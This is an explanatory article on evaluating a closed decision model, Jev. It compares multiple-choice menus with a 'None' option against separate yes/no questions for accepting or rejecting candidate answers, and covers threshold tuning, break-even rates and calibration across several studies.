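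Jev always had a correct option available, so normalization doesn't explain these failures. "None" covers the case where every other option is wrong, and either "true" or "false" is correct for any single candidate. The true/false and yes/no forms both divide a total probability of one between the same two possibilities, so the difference between 27% and 99% must come from how Jev handles the two question types, which TypeSafe hasn't explained.

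Porcedda found a similar difference on other problems, where Jev's Choice gave "True" too much probability and its yes/no type came much closer to the known values. The error was also roughly the same size in both studies. On Porcedda's fitted curve, a Choice probability of about 0.76 for "True" corresponds to an even chance. Zhong and colleagues found that the best threshold for accepting a candidate in the true/false form was 0.74 for sums and between 0.66 and 0.80 for three other tasks. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.74 increased accuracy on the sums from 61% to 86% when the answer was listed and from 27% to 90% when it was missing.

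### Why does the menu fail?

Jev can match numbers reliably. When the researchers included the computed result in the request, the menu rejected all 100 lists that lacked it. The menu rejects far fewer such lists when Jev has to do the calculation itself. In a separate test with 50 problems at each level, it rejected 66% of the lists without the right result when the problem required one addition or subtraction, 4% when it required two and 2% when it required five. When the right result was listed, the menu still chose it at least 90% of the time.

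The yes/no questions stayed accurate through more operations, but their accuracy eventually fell too. After four operations, they were correct on 84% of lists that contained the answer and 90% of lists that didn't. After five, the figures fell to 58% and 66%.

The distance between the wrong candidates and the right result mattered more than the size of the numbers. In a set of inventory problems, the menu rejected 20% of lists whose candidates were off by 1 to 5, but 88% of those whose candidates were off by 195 to 200. Large numbers weren't the cause of the misses, since the menu rejected only 56% of the faulty lists even with single-digit numbers. With larger numbers it rejected between 8% and 14%, with no clear trend as the numbers grew.

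Jev may estimate the result only roughly and then accept the nearest candidate, which would explain why it detects large errors but misses small ones. This wouldn't explain two results from the yes/no questions. Jev rejected nearly every candidate that was off by only one, two or three, and its accuracy on the inventory problems fell from 100% to 84% as the wrong candidates got further from the correct answer.

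Changing the label didn't help. With the menu, Jev rejected 9% of the faulty lists when the extra option was called "Other" and 6% when it was called "None of the above". Moving "None" to other positions didn't help much either. The researchers tried it in four positions on 40 inventory lists that Jev had failed to reject, and in the best position Jev rejected only five of them.

The failure occurs only on certain tasks. On 64 questions about refund policies and 64 about logical eligibility, Jev made no mistakes, whether or not the right answer was listed. The table shows some other results for the menu.

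| Task | Correct when the answer is listed | Correct when it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a number | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Converting units | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Multiplying three numbers | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Subtracting a product from a number | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Dividing and rounding up | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Updating an inventory | 127 of 128 | 14 of 128 |
| Calendar arithmetic | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

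Testing only refund policies would have made a "None" option look like a complete solution. For sums, the simplest fix may be to do the arithmetic in ordinary code. For example, a program that matches payments to invoices can subtract the credits from the charges and give Jev the totals to compare.

### Rejecting a list when "None" gets 0.03

Jev rarely gave "None" the highest probability on the sums, but it usually gave it a higher probability when the right result was missing than when it was listed. Zhong and colleagues based a new rule on this difference. It rejects the list if the probability of "None" is at least some threshold, and otherwise takes the most probable candidate. To choose the threshold for each task, they tried every hundredth from 0 to 1 on 20 separate problems, each with and without its answer listed, and kept the value with the best average accuracy over the two kinds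 of list.

For sums, the threshold was 0.03. Suppose Jev assigns probabilities of 0.90 to 639, 0.04 to 642, 0.01 to 644 and 0.05 to "None". The default rule accepts 639, while the new rule rejects the list. On the 100 test problems, the new rule rejected 79% of the lists without the answer, up from 7%. It was correct on 97% of the lists with the answer, down from 99%.

The rule can only add rejections. If "None" has the highest of four probabilities, it has at least 0.25, so the new rule also rejects every list that the default rejects. The caller gains 72 percentage points on lists without the answer and loses 2 on lists with it. If q is the share of lists that lack the answer, overall accuracy changes by

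0.72q − 0.02(1 − q)

The new rule gets more questions right than the default when q, the share of lists that lack the answer, is more than 0.02 / 0.74, or about 2.7%. For example, if 50 of 1,000 lists lack the answer, the default rule gets about 944 right and the new rule 961. If only 10 lack it, the default gets about 981 right and the new rule 968.

The break-even point of 2.7% holds only if all errors are equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a good list, the rule is worth using once about 0.3% of lists lack the answer. The estimate is also rough, because it is based on a loss of only two lists in 100. Given that result, the true loss could still be 7%, which would raise the break-even point to about 9%.

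The researchers also tuned thresholds for the yes/no questions. The next table compares the methods on four tasks. The first number in each pair is the accuracy in percent when the correct answer is listed, and the second is the accuracy when it is missing. The break-even column gives the share of questions with the correct answer missing above which the tuned menu beats the default menu.

| Task | Default menu | Tuned menu | Break-even | Yes/no at 0.5 | Tuned yes/no |
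|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 99 / 7 | 97 / 79 | 2.7% | 97 / 99 | 97 / 99 |
| Purchase totals | 94 / 24 | 86 / 79 | 13% | 73 / 76 | 87 / 97 |
| Times | 100 / 61 | 100 / 90 | 0% | 100 / 99 | 100 / 99 |
| Counting | 98 / 91 | 95 / 98 | 29% | 99 / 96 | 99 / 96 |

Tuned yes/no questions did at least as well as the tuned menu everywhere except on the counting lists that lacked the answer, where they got one fewer right. For sums and times, the yes/no questions needed no tuning because 0.5 was already the best threshold.

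Purchase totals, which multiply a quantity by a price and add another number, were harder. At a threshold of 0.5, the yes/no questions were correct on only 73% of the lists that contained the answer, compared with 94% for the menu. Switching from the default menu to yes/no questions would therefore improve accuracy only if more than 29% of lists lacked the answer. With the tuned threshold of 0.90, switching would improve accuracy if more than about 9% of lists lacked it.

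These comparisons somewhat understate how well the yes/no questions can work, because a list counted as an error whenever Jev accepted more than one candidate. A program could accept only the most probable of them and get some of those lists right.

The tuning also gave equal weight to lists with and without the answer, which would be a poor choice for a company whose lists lack the answer only 5% of the time. On purchase totals, the tuned menu would reduce such a company's overall accuracy from 90.5% to about 85.7%. The company should tune the threshold on examples mixed in its own proportions, which would probably produce a higher threshold.

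### Lists with several correct answers

None of these lists had more than one correct candidate. Munot compared lists with yes/no questions in cases where two or more answers were correct, and the lists usually did better.

He took 497 requests from MetaTool, 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 192 cases from ECtHR. For each option he recorded its probability in the list and the probability of "yes" in a separate question about it. A program then accepted every option at or above a threshold. He counted the result as exact if the program accepted all the correct options and no wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of exact results.

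| Model | MetaTool, list | MetaTool, yes/no | HotpotQA, list | HotpotQA, yes/no | ECtHR, list | ECtHR, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 57 | 31 | 62 | 29 | 52 | 44 |
| Liquid d1 | 46 | 38 | 64 | 27 | 48 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 34 | 24 | 49 | 27 | 54 | 38 |

The yes/no questions did worse in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was Liquid d1 on the court cases, where the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. All the figures are optimistic, because Munot chose the threshold that worked best on the same lists he scored.

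The main reason is that the models ranked the options less well when they judged them separately. No threshold can accept a correct option and reject a wrong one that ranks above it. Jev ranked both correct HotpotQA passages above every wrong one for 83% of the questions when it used the list, but for only 57% when it judged each passage separately.

HotpotQA is an especially hard test for separate questions, because its questions can be answered only by combining passages. In the example about two tennis players, Munot asked whether each player's passage "supports" the answer, and Jev gave "yes" a probability of only 0.14 for Maria Sharapova's passage and 0.31 for Chanda Rubin's.

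A different wording worked much better on this example. When Munot asked whether each passage had information that answers part of the question, Jev gave Rubin's passage 0.63, Sharapova's 0.52 and the others at most 0.10, so a threshold of 0.5 would have picked only the right two. The same threshold would have worked for Liquid d1, which gave the two correct passages 0.81 and 0.52 and the rest at most 0.08. The Choice improved less, because Jev still gave Sharapova's passage only 0.23 there. Munot tried the new wording only on this example. The HotpotQA results in the table all use the "supports" wording, so a better question might have closed some of the gap.

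The comparison also doesn't test the rejection of a whole list, because every list in it had at least two correct options. The best thresholds for the lists were between 0.02 and 0.08. Nearly all the lists had ten options, and a threshold below 1/10 can never reject all ten. The best thresholds for the yes/no questions ranged from 0.05 to 0.63, and any of them could reject a whole list if every probability was low enough. But Munot's comparison excluded the 153 court cases without a violation, so it can't show how often that would happen.

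The two studies are consistent because Jev's yes/no questions were better at rejecting sums that it could check one at a time, while the lists were better at picking out several correct options when some were certain to be present.

A caller without labelled examples has to guess a threshold. At 0.5, the yes/no questions gave exact results for 7% to 49% of the lists, depending on the model and dataset. The list probabilities would almost never give exact results at that threshold, because two options can both reach 0.5 only if each gets exactly 0.5.

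### Simulated populations

A third comparison concerns the probabilities rather than the chosen answers. Tang and Zheng report that rescaled yes/no answers are better calibrated than a Choice, but they don't state by how much. The result comes from *KITE* (2026), in which Hengyu Li used Jev to simulate populations in experiments and had GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive model, answer a fixed sample of the same cases.

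Because of the rescaling, this result is not evidence about rejection. It can be consistent with Munot's finding that separate questions gave worse rankings, because probabilities can rank the options correctly and still be badly calibrated. If a Choice gives too much probability to its top option, as Jev's did in Porcedda's tests, more moderate yes/no answers could have better proportions even if they ranked the options slightly worse.

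Li registered analyses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable one afterwards. However, Tang and Zheng include *KITE* among at least seven papers in which some choice of design, metric or threshold was made after an evaluation.

### Models that write out their working

Zhong and colleagues gave the same lists to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that reasons in writing before it answers. With the menu, it was correct on every sum and every purchase total, whether or not the right answer was listed. Jev's failures on these lists therefore don't come from faulty questions. Qwen could write down 641 before it looked for a match, while Jev returns its decision without written steps. But the sums were easy for a reasoning model, so a perfect score doesn't mean that such models always reject a list that lacks the right answer.

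Qwen did better with the menu than when it judged the candidates separately, the opposite of the result for Jev. When the researchers asked it for a verdict on each of the three candidates in one response, it was correct on 92% of the sums with the answer and 79% of those without it. Almost all of these errors occurred because Qwen reached the response length limit before finishing, so a higher limit might have removed the menu's advantage.

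The label of the extra option can affect a model that writes text more than it affected Jev. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on 300 mathematical word problems in which the last option was always correct. With five options, the model chose that option 17% of the time when it was labelled "Something else" and 32% when it was labelled "None of the above". With eleven options, the label made almost no difference (11% and 12%).

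Tests of rejection need to report results both for lists that contain a correct option and for lists that don't. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested whether models would accept correct summaries of an event log and reject outdated ones. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an open model that has not been further trained on instructions, rejected 98% of the outdated summaries and 98% of the correct ones. CLM-v0.1-8B, a model that compares the meaning of each option with the text, accepted every summary. Qwen would look excellent in a test that used only outdated summaries, as would CLM in a test that used only correct ones.

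*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a design that avoids this mistake and compares two ways of letting a model reject every option. One version lists "none of these" among the options, and the other says in the instructions that there may be no correct option. Both keep the number of options the same when the right answer is removed, because a shorter list could reveal the removal. The design separately measures how often a model answers a question whose right answer is missing and how often it declines one whose right answer is present.

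### Will the thresholds work elsewhere?

The best menu threshold was 0.03 for sums and purchase totals, 0.09 for counting and 0.13 for times. Each was based on only 20 problems. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so 0.03 is only three steps of 0.01 above zero, and rounding alone could determine whether a list is rejected.

Other evidence also suggests that a caller can't reuse a threshold from a different task. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on nine sets of questions about what people know, believe and feel, and kept only answers with a probability of at least 0.90. This threshold kept about 47% of the answers on each of two sets, but 1.8% of the kept answers were wrong on one set and 34.9% on the other. Every question had the right answer among its options, so the threshold failed to transfer even when no right answer was missing.

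The length of the list probably matters too, since a longer list could lower or raise the probability of "None". Zhong's group used only three candidates, so a caller with 20 retrieved invoices would need to choose the threshold again using lists of 20. The researchers also made up all their problems, and they leave testing on lists retrieved in real use to future work.

Jev has changed since these tests. Munot used version 1.13.0, and all the early papers in Tang and Zheng's audit that name a version used 1.13. By November 2026, *AdaMenu* (2026) was getting answers from version 1.14, dated 14 October. *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (2026) measured a small overall gain, from 68.77 to 69.24 points, but the new version did worse on knowledge and grading tasks. Such a small average change does not show whether the menu has become better at rejecting sums, and even a slight shift in the probability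 of "None" could make 0.03 the wrong threshold.

Because Jev is closed, outside researchers can't look inside it to see why a menu and a yes/no question lead to different decisions. Its answers also vary slightly between identical requests. Tang and Zheng cite one test in which 4 of 510 labels changed when the requests were repeated. That is far too little variation to explain a gap between 7% and 99%, but enough to affect a comparison that depends on two lists in 100.

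The difference between Jev's question types has the strongest independent support, because Porcedda also found it with other problems and another measure. The 0.03 threshold has much weaker support, because it is based on one group's tests of one model. Zhong's group didn't test Liquid d1 or GPT-6 Luna Decisions, and by 9 November 2026 the model marketplace OpenRouter offered 13 decision models. The arithmetic test would be easy to repeat on these models, because a program can generate the sums, the wrong candidates and the correct decisions without human labelling.
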